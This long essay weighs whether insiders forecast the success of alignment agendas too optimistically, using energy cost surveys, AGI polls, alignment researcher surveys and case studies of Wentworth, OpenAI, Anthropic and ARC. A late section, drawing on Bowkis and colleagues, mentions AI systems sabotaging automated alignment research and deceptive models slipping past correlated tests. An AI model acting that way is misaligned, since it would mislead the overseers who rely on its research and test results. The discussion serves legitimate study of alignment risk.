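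Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016), in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, surveyed 163 leading wind power experts, many of whom presumably had good reason to make wind sound promising. Costs then fell so fast that experts in a new survey expected costs in 2050 to be half what the first group had predicted (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, 2021).

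One reason these experts' forecasts were too slow, while trial investigators' were too fast, is that the experts were extrapolating. Turbines already worked, so experts could assume costs would keep falling at the same rate. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind's learning rate (roughly, the percentage fall in cost per doubling of capacity) then rose to between two and four times its long-term trend. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. An investigator starting a new trial has no comparable trend to extrapolate and has to forecast from a plan.

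Reputation may have mattered too. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. This fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, which predicts that forecasters will shade their estimates toward the consensus. In this case, the consensus underestimated how fast costs would fall.

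The comparison also involves some selection, because a technology that never reached the market has no cost in 2019, so experts who were too hopeful about it can't be included. Meng's co-author Anadon, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, adds that the analysis covers one period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. The six technologies therefore provide much less evidence than six independent ones would. Even so, *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many forecasts are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

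Medical experts can also overestimate how long a project will take. In mid-2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked vaccine experts when a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). The experts generally saw a publicly available vaccine in summer 2021 as the best case and thought it might take until 2022, according to the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*. Regulators approved the first vaccines before the end of 2020, within 326 days of the sequencing of the virus's genome (*Pandemic preparedness and response*).

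Kane and colleagues had warned that past experience might be a poor guide because the effort was unprecedented. The experts were also forecasting when the first of many teams would succeed. If ten teams work independently, each with a median of four years and the same spread as in the earlier examples (0.7 on the log scale), the first will typically finish in about 1.4 years. The group could therefore be too pessimistic about the first success even if every team was too optimistic about its own date.

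For alignment, the direction of the bias therefore depends on what would make an agenda succeed. If success depends on one team carrying out a long plan, the record of clinical trials suggests that insiders' dates will be too early. If many teams are trying, or if money, people or AI systems that can do research arrive much faster than insiders expect, the dates could be too late. But people already knew how to make wind turbines and vaccines, and more effort doesn't help as reliably when nobody knows whether a method can work.

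Energy researchers have also tried asking experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, instead of what it will cost, and then looking up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that ranges produced this way overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs for three established technologies. A funder could likewise ask alignment insiders which steps remain and which of those someone has already done in a simpler setting. To turn the answers into a date, the funder would still need a set of finished agendas to compare them with.

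## Surveys that compare insiders with other experts

The clinical trial survey compared investigators' forecasts with results. Too few alignment agendas have finished to do the same for their insiders, but surveyors can still ask people with different levels of involvement in an agenda the same question and compare their answers.

The difference between insiders' and outsiders' estimates reflects both selection and knowledge, as in the earlier example where insiders said 8 years and outsiders said 20. Insiders' knowledge can also offset part of the selection effect. If selection made their first estimates 15 years earlier than the outsiders', and disappointing experiments have since added 3 years to them, the gap is only 12 years. Insiders who agree with outsiders may therefore still be biased.

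Insiders usually know more than outsiders and have more at stake, so it is more informative to compare people who know about the same amount but have different amounts to gain.

### Experts who rate their own knowledge

In a technology Delphi, a large group of experts predict when innovations will arrive, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Respondents often rate their own knowledge of each topic, so a single survey can include people with different levels of expertise. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compares self-rated top experts with the other respondents in a 1993 German Delphi and a 1998 Austrian one.

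The more highly people rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. The second comparison better separates stakes from knowledge because everyone in it claimed to know the topic well, but business experts may have known about unpublished work at their companies.

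Companies in the Austrian exercise may also have had a reason to exaggerate. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), the exercise was meant to identify national research strengths with lasting potential, so a company could hope to benefit if its field looked strong.

Tichy calls the top experts' optimism a bias and attributes it to their involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to realize an innovation and get people to adopt it. But the Austrian survey had a standard horizon of 15 years, and most of that period still lay ahead when he wrote, so it was too early to tell whether the top experts were too optimistic or the others too pessimistic. Self-ratings are also a problem, because a generally confident person may both overrate her knowledge and expect early success. In that case, her closeness to the topic would not explain her optimism.

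The optimism was strongest for organizational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. Tichy thinks the experts underestimated how long adoption takes, and adoption causes most of the remaining delay when a technology already nearly works. An alignment researcher might likewise judge quite well when her deception detector will work in the laboratory but be much too hopeful about when AI companies will rely on it, so a survey should ask her for both dates.

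### When industry is the pessimistic group

Energy researchers have made similar comparisons using expert elicitations, structured surveys that ask experts for a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined 67 experts' estimates of the cost of building nuclear plants in 2030. Industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher. Industry experts were therefore the most pessimistic group, unlike in Tichy's surveys, where people in business were the most optimistic.

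Seventeen of the nuclear experts also met to discuss the reasons for their estimates. Only a few changed their answers, and only slightly, so they probably didn't disagree because some of them had overlooked a simple fact.

Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini extended the analysis to 169 experts and five technologies in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*. They looked at each expert's best case, meaning a cost so low that the expert saw only a 10% chance of an even lower one.

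| Technology | Academics compared with industry | Public sector compared with industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | More optimistic | More optimistic |
| Carbon capture | More optimistic (weak evidence, 18 estimates) | No clear difference |
| Bioelectricity | No clear difference | More optimistic |
| Solar power | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Biofuels | More pessimistic | More pessimistic |

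Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues (2015) found in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* that affiliation didn't affect experts' central estimates for solar power either. A funder who learned from the nuclear surveys that academics are optimistic, and then discounted academics' forecasts for biofuels, would widen the gap between those forecasts and industry's.

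Nemet and colleagues suggest that experts rely on whatever experience comes to mind most easily. Companies in Europe and the United States had installed a lot of solar power in recent decades, which may have given academics and industry a similar sense of its costs. Companies had built few nuclear plants in that time, so academics and industry had less experience of nuclear power in common.

Employers may also be a poor guide to who has a stake in a technology's success. An academic who designs new reactors has staked her career on those reactors becoming cheap, while an engineer at a power company may only need to know what a plant will cost. Alignment surveys face the same problem, because the founder of an agenda may work at a university and most employees of an AI company have never worked on that agenda. A survey that sorts people by employer could therefore miss the selection effect.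 Asking respondents which agendas they work on, and which they have considered and rejected, would work better.

Private-sector experts were also more certain than academics, whose uncertainty ranges were about 12% wider, although nuclear power accounts for most of that difference. If alignment insiders are similarly certain, their estimates will need wider ranges as well as later dates.

Tichy and Nemet's group both recommend a mixed panel. In *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, an overview of these elicitations, Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues add that a panel's diversity matters more than its size. Because experts on the same technology share much of their knowledge, each one after the first three or four adds little, according to some research. If so, a funder with ten insiders' estimates would probably learn more from one well-informed outsider than from ten more insiders.

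A mixed panel can still be wrong as a whole. According to the same overview, nuclear costs have mostly risen, but experts were more optimistic about them than that record would suggest. For solar power, most of the elicitations took place before prices began to fall steeply in 2010, and experts from every sector may have missed the change.

### Early forecasts of human-level AI

In a dataset of predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers, although they weren't building it. If that difference is real, interest in the subject may be enough to select for people who predict early dates, even when they have no career at stake. But these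 comparisons rest on small samples of people who were hard to classify.

The gap is a reasonable guess at an upper bound on the selection effect, but the bound holds only if nothing else made the AGI researchers' dates later. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could have made their dates earlier or later. If AGI researchers knew better than their colleagues how hard the problem was, this knowledge would have made their dates later and hidden part of the selection effect, which could then be larger than two decades.

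AI Impacts also argues that most of the bias is in the AGI researchers' estimates, because there are far fewer of them. If they are a tenth of all AI researchers and the average estimate across the whole field is right, the 20-year gap means that the AGI researchers are 18 years too early and the others are 2 years too late. If the groups were the same size, each would be off by 10 years.

This argument, like the earlier example of weighting insiders and outsiders by group size, assumes that the field's average estimate is right. If that average is 15 years too late, the AGI researchers' estimate is only 3 years too early and everyone else's is 17 years too late.

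AGI researchers are a small group, but they also made a large share of the predictions. Since 2000, the dataset includes 13 statements from them and 16 from other AI researchers. A simple average of these 29 would be about 9 years earlier than the other researchers' typical answer. If AGI researchers are a tenth of the field, an average weighted by each group's size would be only 2 years earlier, so overcounting them shifts the average by about 7 years.

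Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares a 1973 poll with a database of published predictions, which were mostly volunteered. In the poll, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 63 experts working in or around AI how long it would take to reach adult human-level AI. None chose 5 years, 1 chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50 and 26 chose more than 50. These estimates were much later than those in the database, which suggests that people who expect human-level AI sooner are more likely to publish their predictions.

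Stuart calls the poll "a single datapoint" and warns that the way the answers were grouped could create a false difference. To make the two sets comparable, he put each published prediction in the closest of Michie's categories, and the gap remained. But this counts a published prediction of 30 years as 20, while a polled expert who expected 30 years might have chosen 50 if he read the options as upper limits. That would make the polled experts look more pessimistic than they were. The published predictions also came from many years, when the state of AI was different.

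AI progress since these two comparisons were made has changed how they look. The 17 experts in Michie's poll who chose 20 years or less were clearly wrong. Those who chose 50 years were predicting 2023, by which time AI systems could hold a conversation and write working programs, so their answer looks much better than it would have a decade earlier. The same progress weakens the case that the AGI researchers in AI Impacts' comparison were the ones who were wrong. If human-level AI arrives about when they expected, most of the two-decade gap will have been due to their colleagues' pessimism. Forecasts of AI progress with definite outcomes are a better test of which group to trust.

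### What alignment researchers think, and what they think others think

Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers directly. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "alignment research is on track to solve alignment", then estimated how far the alignment community as a whole agreed.

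About 18% of the roughly 125 respondents led or helped lead an alignment organization, and the sample included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for at least two years.

AE Studio has since written on its alignment page that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. "Top" overstates the sample's experience, since most respondents had been in the field for less than two years. The result also suits the company, which pursues neglected approaches to alignment and argues that the field needs more of them. Berg and colleagues disclose this interest and have published the anonymized data, so anyone can check their analysis.

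The question is vaguer than the ones about energy costs. In their overview, Verdolini and colleagues say a good elicitation question must pass a "clarity test", meaning everyone could agree on the answer once the event has taken place. Two people could watch the same research for ten years and still disagree about whether it had been on track to solve alignment. The answers also concern the whole field, so they don't show how soon respondents expect their own agendas to succeed.

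Respondents were more hopeful about a weaker goal, making significant progress on alignment before AGI. They were significantly more optimistic about this than they expected the community to be. Berg and colleagues describe them as "explicitly not pessimistic", though respondents could fit that description and still doubt that the field will solve the whole problem in time.

We would expect this result if researchers sounded gloomier in public than they felt. They would take their colleagues' gloom at face value, but give more hopeful answers themselves in an anonymous survey. The result is probably the best evidence so far of pessimism signaling among alignment researchers, because it compares private views with a group's reputation instead of relying on a few people's recollections.

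But respondents may have overestimated their colleagues' pessimism without anyone pretending to be pessimistic. In free-text responses, they described the community as small and overly influenced by a few thought leaders. If those leaders are sincerely pessimistic and talk more than everyone else, the community will seem gloomier than it is. Respondents also thought their colleagues' AI timelines were shorter than they were. That could explain why they underestimated their colleagues' hopefulness, since someone who expects AGI soon has less reason to hope for much progress before it arrives.

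The respondents' guesses about the whole community might have been right. Berg and colleagues compared them only with the answers of people who chose to fill in the survey. If hopeful people were more willing to take part, the community could be as gloomy as respondents thought.

The survey also measured optimism as a personality trait, with items such as having a "glass-half-full" mentality, and found a group of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organizations. The people who present an agenda to funders may therefore be more optimistic by temperament than the people who work on it. This probably has only a modest effect on estimated dates, since selecting on self-described optimism shortened a 20-year estimate to about 16 years in the earlier calculation.

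### Popular agendas and crowded ones

Respondents predicted well how the community would rank research directions, with evaluations and interpretability at the top and theoretical work at the bottom, so they weren't wrong about their colleagues in general.

A ranking like this could partly reflect how many people work on each direction. Suppose everyone rates their own direction 4.5 out of 5 and every other direction 3. If 40% of respondents work on interpretability and 5% on theory, interpretability averages 3.6 and theory just under 3.1, even though people who work on neither rate both 3. A newcomer who used the averages to judge which direction is more promising would be misled, and if she then joined interpretability, she would raise its average further.

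Berg and colleagues prefer another explanation, which is that evaluations and interpretability offer more tangible and prestigious progress in the short term. They suspect that these directions are a local optimum: they look better than the nearby alternatives but aren't the best strategy overall. But they say their own neglected approaches would likely fall into the unpopular theoretical category. Since researchers tend to underrate rival agendas, their doubts about interpretability warrant skepticism, just as an interpretability researcher's enthusiasm does.

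A survey could reduce the problem by asking respondents what they work on and having them rate every agenda, including their own. The surveyors could then report insiders' and outsiders' average ratings separately for each agenda. The difference would still reflect both selection and knowledge, but headcount would no longer affect the ranking. The survey could also ask how long each person has worked on their agenda. If newcomers rate their own agenda much higher than outsiders do, knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because newcomers haven't had time to learn much that outsiders don't know.

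### People who don't answer

Everyone in a survey chose which field or agenda to work on and also chose to answer. The choice to answer can bias a comparison of insiders with outsiders even if the surveyors invite a representative sample of both.

In the earlier example of a 20-year agenda, insiders estimated 7 years and outsiders 24.5. The outsiders included vocal skeptics, who estimated 58 years, and a much larger group of moderates, who estimated 20. Suppose 30% of the skeptics answer a survey about the agenda, because they have something to say, but only 5% of the moderates do. The average among outsiders who respond is then about 37 years. The gap between insiders and outsiders has grown from 17.5 years to about 30, although nobody has changed their mind or misreported their estimate.

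Knowledge can also affect who answers. In most of the twelve fields of a 1998 German technology Delphi, people who knew more about a topic were more likely to take part in the second round. If knowledgeable people are also more optimistic, as Tichy found in the earlier surveys, the average could become more optimistic between rounds just because less knowledgeable people drop out.

The way surveyors collect answers may matter too. In the energy elicitations, experts interviewed in person gave uncertainty ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by mail, mainly because their best cases were more optimistic. Nemet and colleagues think a good interviewer can get people to consider more possibilities. They add that experts willing to sit through an interview may have had broader views to begin with.

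AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!* was an open, anonymous call, so it has no response rate, and the surveyors can't follow up with people who ignored it. The company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent through 9 March 2024. It gave $3,720 to AI safety organizations, enough to cover 93 people, so some of the roughly 125 respondents may have answered without that incentive. If they were more hopeful than the others, that would suggest that people who didn't respond are less hopeful than those who did.

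Organizers can also choose the respondents themselves. For *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the organizers first polled a panel of 15 people to compare them with whoever answered the open poll. With a panel, organizers know whom they asked, but they have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher, and this panel included the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo.

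Even a complete list of current alignment researchers omits those who have left, some of whom left feeling optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. The article disputes his view, but David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more hopeful. He has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. If many researchers have changed their minds since 2024, the AE Studio survey is out of date. If the most hopeful of them have also changed jobs, a new survey of people still working on alignment would find more pessimism than if they had stayed.

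## What alignment researchers have forecast for their own agendas

Alignment researchers rarely publish a date by which they expect their own agenda to succeed. But a few researchers and companies have given dates or odds, and some later reported how the work went.

As of October 2026, the most informative cases were one researcher's yearly reports, several goals that AI companies set themselves, and the odds of success that staff at a small research organization gave their own plan. In each case, people responsible for the work stated a date or a probability, and enough has happened since to check at least part of the forecast. These people aren't a random sample of alignment researchers, most of whom have never publicly given a date or probability for their own agenda.

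### Forecasts and targets

A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a target is what they are trying to achieve and may expect to miss. A team leader might set a four-year target that she gives one chance in five, because an ambitious date makes everyone work faster. If the team then misses it, her judgement wasn't necessarily wrong.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave both a target date and a forecast in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). The two descriptions of success aren't identical, but recording 2027 as his forecast would make him look several years more optimistic than he was.

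People can also be too confident of meeting their targets, as the trial investigators were with their registered completion dates. So a funder shouldn't assume that a researcher with an ambitious target privately expects to miss it. The funder has to ask her how likely she is to meet it.

### Wentworth's yearly reports

Alignment researcher John Wentworth has written about his plan for solving alignment at the end of every year since 2021. He studies natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would form if they learned from the same environment ("tree" may be one). He hopes to understand them well enough to find human concepts inside an AI system and make a good one the system's goal.

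In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth gave his plan a better than 50% chance of working before AGI arrives, and his median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away. In *The Plan - 2022 Update*, he wrote that those odds were an outside view that allowed for the planning fallacy and bad surprises. Based on his sense of how fast the work was going, he had privately estimated that the plan would take about eight years. He expected to spend three of them on theory and five on making the theory work in practice, with some overlap.

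These numbers give a rough estimate of his allowance. For the plan to have an even chance of beating AGI, its median date must be about the same as AGI's. The middle of his AGI range is 12.5 years, which is 56% more than eight. He thought the odds were better than even, so his allowance was probably less than 56%, and smaller still if he saw some chance that the plan would never work. Wentworth corrected for the planning fallacy, which few people do, but probably not by enough to cover even the thesis students' 64% overrun.

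| End of | Odds or date for the plan | Nearer-term expectation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% in time; privately, about 8 years | Efficient algorithms by mid-2022; a workable paradigm in about 5 years | No such algorithms by late 2022; the 5 years end in late 2026 |
| 2022 | On schedule, with 7 years left | 40% chance that the field converges on decoding the internal language of neural networks within 1–2 years | By the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope of a shared paradigm soon |
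| 2023 | None | A simple product, if tests on an image generator succeeded | A prototype image editor that didn't work very well |
| 2024 | Below 50% for a good outcome | A three- to fourfold productivity gain needed to be on track | No new odds or date in 2025 |
| 2025 | None | The next theoretical advance, of unknown form | Open |

#### On schedule after a missed goal

In 2021, Wentworth expected, or at least hoped, to have efficient algorithms for extracting natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. He wrote in his 2022 update that this "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, though a related experiment on a small image-generating network went well. He also spent much of the year at conferences and training newcomers, and planned to cut back on both.

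He still judged that progress matched his eight-year estimate and might be slightly ahead of it, because the theory had advanced considerably faster than expected. He may have been right, since a researcher can miss one milestone and beat another. But he described both the estimate and his judgement that he was on schedule as gut feelings about the rate of progress. If his gut feeling was too optimistic in 2021, it probably still was in 2022, and the second judgement couldn't have revealed the error. The missed algorithms were independent evidence, because he had named them in advance and could tell whether he had them.

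Wentworth also wrote that when theory moves fast and practice moves slowly, it can be a warning sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, though the differences were too small to worry him yet. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and his collaborator David Lorell made the next serious attempt at a practical application, spending three to four months on an image editor based on the theory. It didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that they came to consider the project a major mistake.

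#### Goals that moved, and help that didn't come

In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth gave no new odds or date for his own agenda, but he repeated an old estimate of about a 10% chance that a rival approach, ordinary training methods, would be enough to align AI. His plan had also changed since 2021, when it ended with an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. By 2022, he thought researchers should find out which of several goals an AI's internal concepts could express, and the 2023 plan was to search those concepts for a good goal. Researchers should change their plans when they learn something, but anyone who scores the eight-year estimate will have to decide which version of success it refers to.

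By the end of 2024, Wentworth had lowered his odds of a good outcome to below 50%. He explained that much of his earlier optimism had depended on other people. He had expected alignment to become a field with agreed questions and tools, after which progress would speed up. He had now largely given up on that happening soon and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. Earlier that year, the two had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible but not easy, since working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his productivity.

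Wentworth didn't define "on track". If he meant finishing within the five years left in his private estimate, he and Lorell would have needed 15 to 20 years at their current pace. The eight-year estimate therefore seems to have depended on help that never arrived, though he hadn't stated that condition alongside it.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) described natural latents, a mathematical tool he developed with Lorell, as a major foothold on the problem. He called their search for the next foothold "wide open, very exploratory". One reader quoted the previous year's productivity estimate and replied that the pair didn't seem to be making much progress relative to how close they had said they were.

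#### What can be scored so far

The eight years run until late 2029, so nobody can score that estimate yet. At the end of 2021, Wentworth forecast a workable paradigm in about five years, so that forecast is nearly due. He described a field with a general roadmap and toolset, which he now doubts is coming soon. He had also allowed for a weaker version, in which he would have a workable paradigm even if nobody else adopted it. Natural latents might count toward that, but he hardly has a roadmap if he doesn't know what the next advance will look like.

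The theory is also taking longer than the three years he expected, and was unfinished after four. If the practical work runs late in the same proportion, the eight years become at least 10.7. This calculation is crude because he expected the two kinds of work to overlap.

The 40% forecast is harder to judge. Interpretability did become popular, but Wentworth thinks most of the field studies the wrong kind of network, and he doesn't think it has found its paradigm. Even if the forecast counts as a miss, one miss at 40% is almost no evidence about calibration.

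The nearer-term evidence suggests that Wentworth was optimistic, mostly about practical applications and what other people would do. It doesn't suggest that he exaggerated to attract support, since his private estimate was more hopeful than his published odds, and he publicly lowered those odds when his hopes for the field faded.

### Two company goals that aren't due yet

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then have it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It said it was optimistic, though success wasn't guaranteed.

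OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, after both leaders had resigned. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Someone at OpenAI or elsewhere could still solve the problem by July 2027, when the four years end.

Leaving this case out because the team never got its four years would make the record of alignment agendas look better than it is. Teams lose their leaders or their funding quite often, and a forecast of when an agenda will succeed should allow for that. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of success if it survives for four years, and a 20% chance of being closed down in each year. It has a 41% chance of surviving, so its overall chance of success is only about 20%. A leader who plans the research in detail may think hard about the 50% but forget to allow for the risk of closure.

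Anthropic's interpretability goal isn't due yet either. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, so the deadline is three or fifteen months away. It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in a model. Researchers can deliberately train problems into models and count how many an interpretability tool finds, but a tool that finds nine out of ten of these could still miss most of the problems that arise unintentionally.

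As of 2026, researchers outside Anthropic didn't treat such tools as reliable detectors of misalignment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute classify probes that read a model's internal activity as proxies for alignment, alongside honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models. Someone still has to judge what the results mean for the system in question. The paper is about future systems more capable than today's, so it doesn't show that Anthropic will miss its goal for the models of 2027.

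### Odds without a date

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small organization that works on alignment theory. Its executive director is Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to MATS's *Paul Christiano*. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analyzing the model itself, without waiting for it to do so in a test. Developers could then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

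After working at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, David Matolcsi wrote a series of posts about obstacles to its plans. ARC recommends these posts to its readers. As he understood it, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of succeeding, while his own estimate was much lower. He added that a 10–20% chance would clearly make the work worth doing, and that he thought it might produce a useful practical technique even if the full plan failed.

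These odds are much lower than the 60% chance that trial investigators gave for a positive result. If ARC's staff joined because they liked the agenda, that selection didn't lead them to expect success. It could still have raised their estimates, since people who thought the chance was 1% would presumably have worked on something else. People will join a long shot with a huge payoff at much lower odds than they would accept for a clinical trial.

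A plan with several parts can also have low odds even when the researchers behind it are hopeful about each part. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent account in which one ARC researcher speaks only for himself, lists four ingredients that the plan needs and an optional fifth. If each of the four had an independent 60% chance of working, the plan would have about a 13% chance. ARC's staff may not have arrived at their odds this way.

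The 10–20% odds have no date attached, so they can't be shown wrong by any particular year. ARC's shorter-term expectations are more informative. An earlier version of the plan had three parts: formally defining what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, finding such explanations, and checking whether a particular instance of the behaviour happened for the reason given. Its author expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months, and regarded finding explanations as the main risk.

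"Significant progress" is too vague to score, but neither part is finished. According to Matolcsi, attempts at a formal language for such arguments had made little progress, and ARC had made that project a lower priority. The third part is now optional. In the more recent account, ARC's researcher writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

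ARC has made faster progress on a different problem, estimating a network's average output. One way is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. Another is to calculate an estimate from the network's weights. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some method that uses the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. It has found an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type. Anyone can check this result by giving both methods the same computing time and comparing their errors. But random networks haven't learned anything, and the hard part is extending the method to trained ones.

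The same researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of that harder kind, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag". He doesn't say how long he would wait for such examples before changing his mind. The closest he comes to giving a date is saying that it will be years before ARC can test its ideas about what an AI should be aligned to.

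ARC's staff have sounded more hopeful about the pace of the work than about its final success. In a post on ARC's site, one staff member called its theoretical progress in 2025 the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC said its answers to Matolcsi's objections had become bolder and easier to prove wrong, which would help ARC succeed or fail faster. Both statements are compatible with a 10–20% chance of success, but a funder who heard only about the pace could easily infer a much higher chance.

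Colleagues may also mean different things by success. One ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that he thought the best case for the agenda rested on an intermediate goal rather than the full plan. That goal was a theory of explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which he thought would quite likely be useful for something. If half of a team answers a survey about the full plan and half about the intermediate goal, the median answer won't be a forecast for either one.

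### When a developer grades its own success

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might totally fail to meet them, so they were targets rather than confident forecasts.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed a human to intervene.

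That is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. A stricter judge might say that an intern who needs help with most half-day tasks can't yet be trusted with one that takes several days. Suppose a system will meet a lenient definition in June 2026 and a strict one in June 2027. A company with a September 2026 deadline can honestly announce success if it uses the lenient definition. Meeting the date then depends as much on the choice of definition as on how well the company predicted its progress.

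OpenAI set the goal, measured the result and announced it, and it had an interest in the answer, though it may well have judged the milestone fairly. The date would be much stronger evidence about forecasting if an outside judge had applied a test fixed in advance. The company could also assign more people and computing power as the deadline approached, which would help it meet even a badly predicted date.

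The research intern is also a capability goal, and meeting it is little evidence of when an alignment agenda will succeed. Bowkis and colleagues explain why progress on alignment is harder to measure. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve, so they quickly find out whether a change has worked. Alignment researchers can't safely test how a very capable model behaves when it could cause serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, which experts may interpret differently.

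Bowkis and colleagues consider plans to have AI systems do more and more of the alignment research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team intended. Such a plan could fail because the AI systems sabotage the work, or because researchers don't find a solution and know they haven't. It could also fail unnoticed, if errors in the research lead people to believe they have succeeded. Everyone working on an agenda could then sincerely believe it had met its target date, even though the problem remained unsolved.

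This could happen if a developer combines evidence badly. Suppose a developer runs five tests for deception, each with a 20% chance of missing a deceptive model. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%, but if all five miss the same models, the chance is 20%. A developer who assumes independence could declare success far too early, even if every test result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI systems produce the research, because systems with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes, and because training them on human approval tends to leave the errors that people don't catch.

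Self-grading therefore adds another optimistic bias. An agenda's record can look good because its researchers forecast well, because they chose an easy definition of success, or because they haven't yet found their mistakes. The algorithms Wentworth lacked in 2022 were a much better test than either company's alignment goal, because he knew what he was looking for and admitted that he didn't have it.

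### Who publishes a forecast

Researchers who expect early success have more reason to publish a date than doubtful researchers do, and companies, like anyone seeking money or recruits, have incentives to announce ambitious dates. The ten insiders' estimates had a median of eight years, but if only the five who expect success within seven years publish, the median published estimate is five years. The published estimates would then be three years more optimistic than the group as a whole, even if nobody exaggerated. The comparison of Michie's 1973 poll with published predictions of human-level AI suggested a similar effect.

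The same thing can happen with a single person's estimates. Wentworth was most specific in 2021 and 2022, when he was hopeful. In 2024, when his odds had fallen, he said he didn't have a firm number, and in 2023 and 2025 he gave no odds or date for the plan. A collection of all his published numbers would therefore mostly reflect his views from the hopeful years. He also revealed his private eight-year estimate only after a year in which he thought it had held up, and might not have mentioned it after a bad year.

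Matolcsi made ARC's more modest odds of 10–20% public after he had left. While he worked there, he had volunteered to write about the agenda, but he kept putting it off because he never felt he understood his colleagues' views well enough. If he had stayed, the estimate might have been mentioned only at the office. Researchers who abandon a direction sometimes explain why in public, so some pessimism is recorded, but those with middling expectations who keep working have little occasion to write anything.

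A funder could reduce this bias by asking every team, at the start of a grant, to define success, estimate how likely it is and when it would come, and state what help the estimate assumes. Teams could update their answers each year, and the funder could publish all of them after a fixed period, whether or not the work went well.

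## Whether skeptics, outsiders and people who have left correct the bias

A funder who doubts the ten insiders' eight-year estimate can ask other people. Outsiders' careers don't depend on the agenda, skeptics have looked hard for its weaknesses, and people who have left have worked on it but no longer need it to succeed. But these groups are also selected in some way, and their members have their own motives. Asking them helps only if their errors are smaller than the insiders' or in the opposite direction.

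### Outsiders forecasting other teams' trials

Outsiders aren't absorbed in the plan they are judging. In the planning fallacy experiments, observers predicted later finishing dates than the students doing the work did, although the observers' dates were too late. Some nonexperts also match or beat experts at prediction, according to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023).

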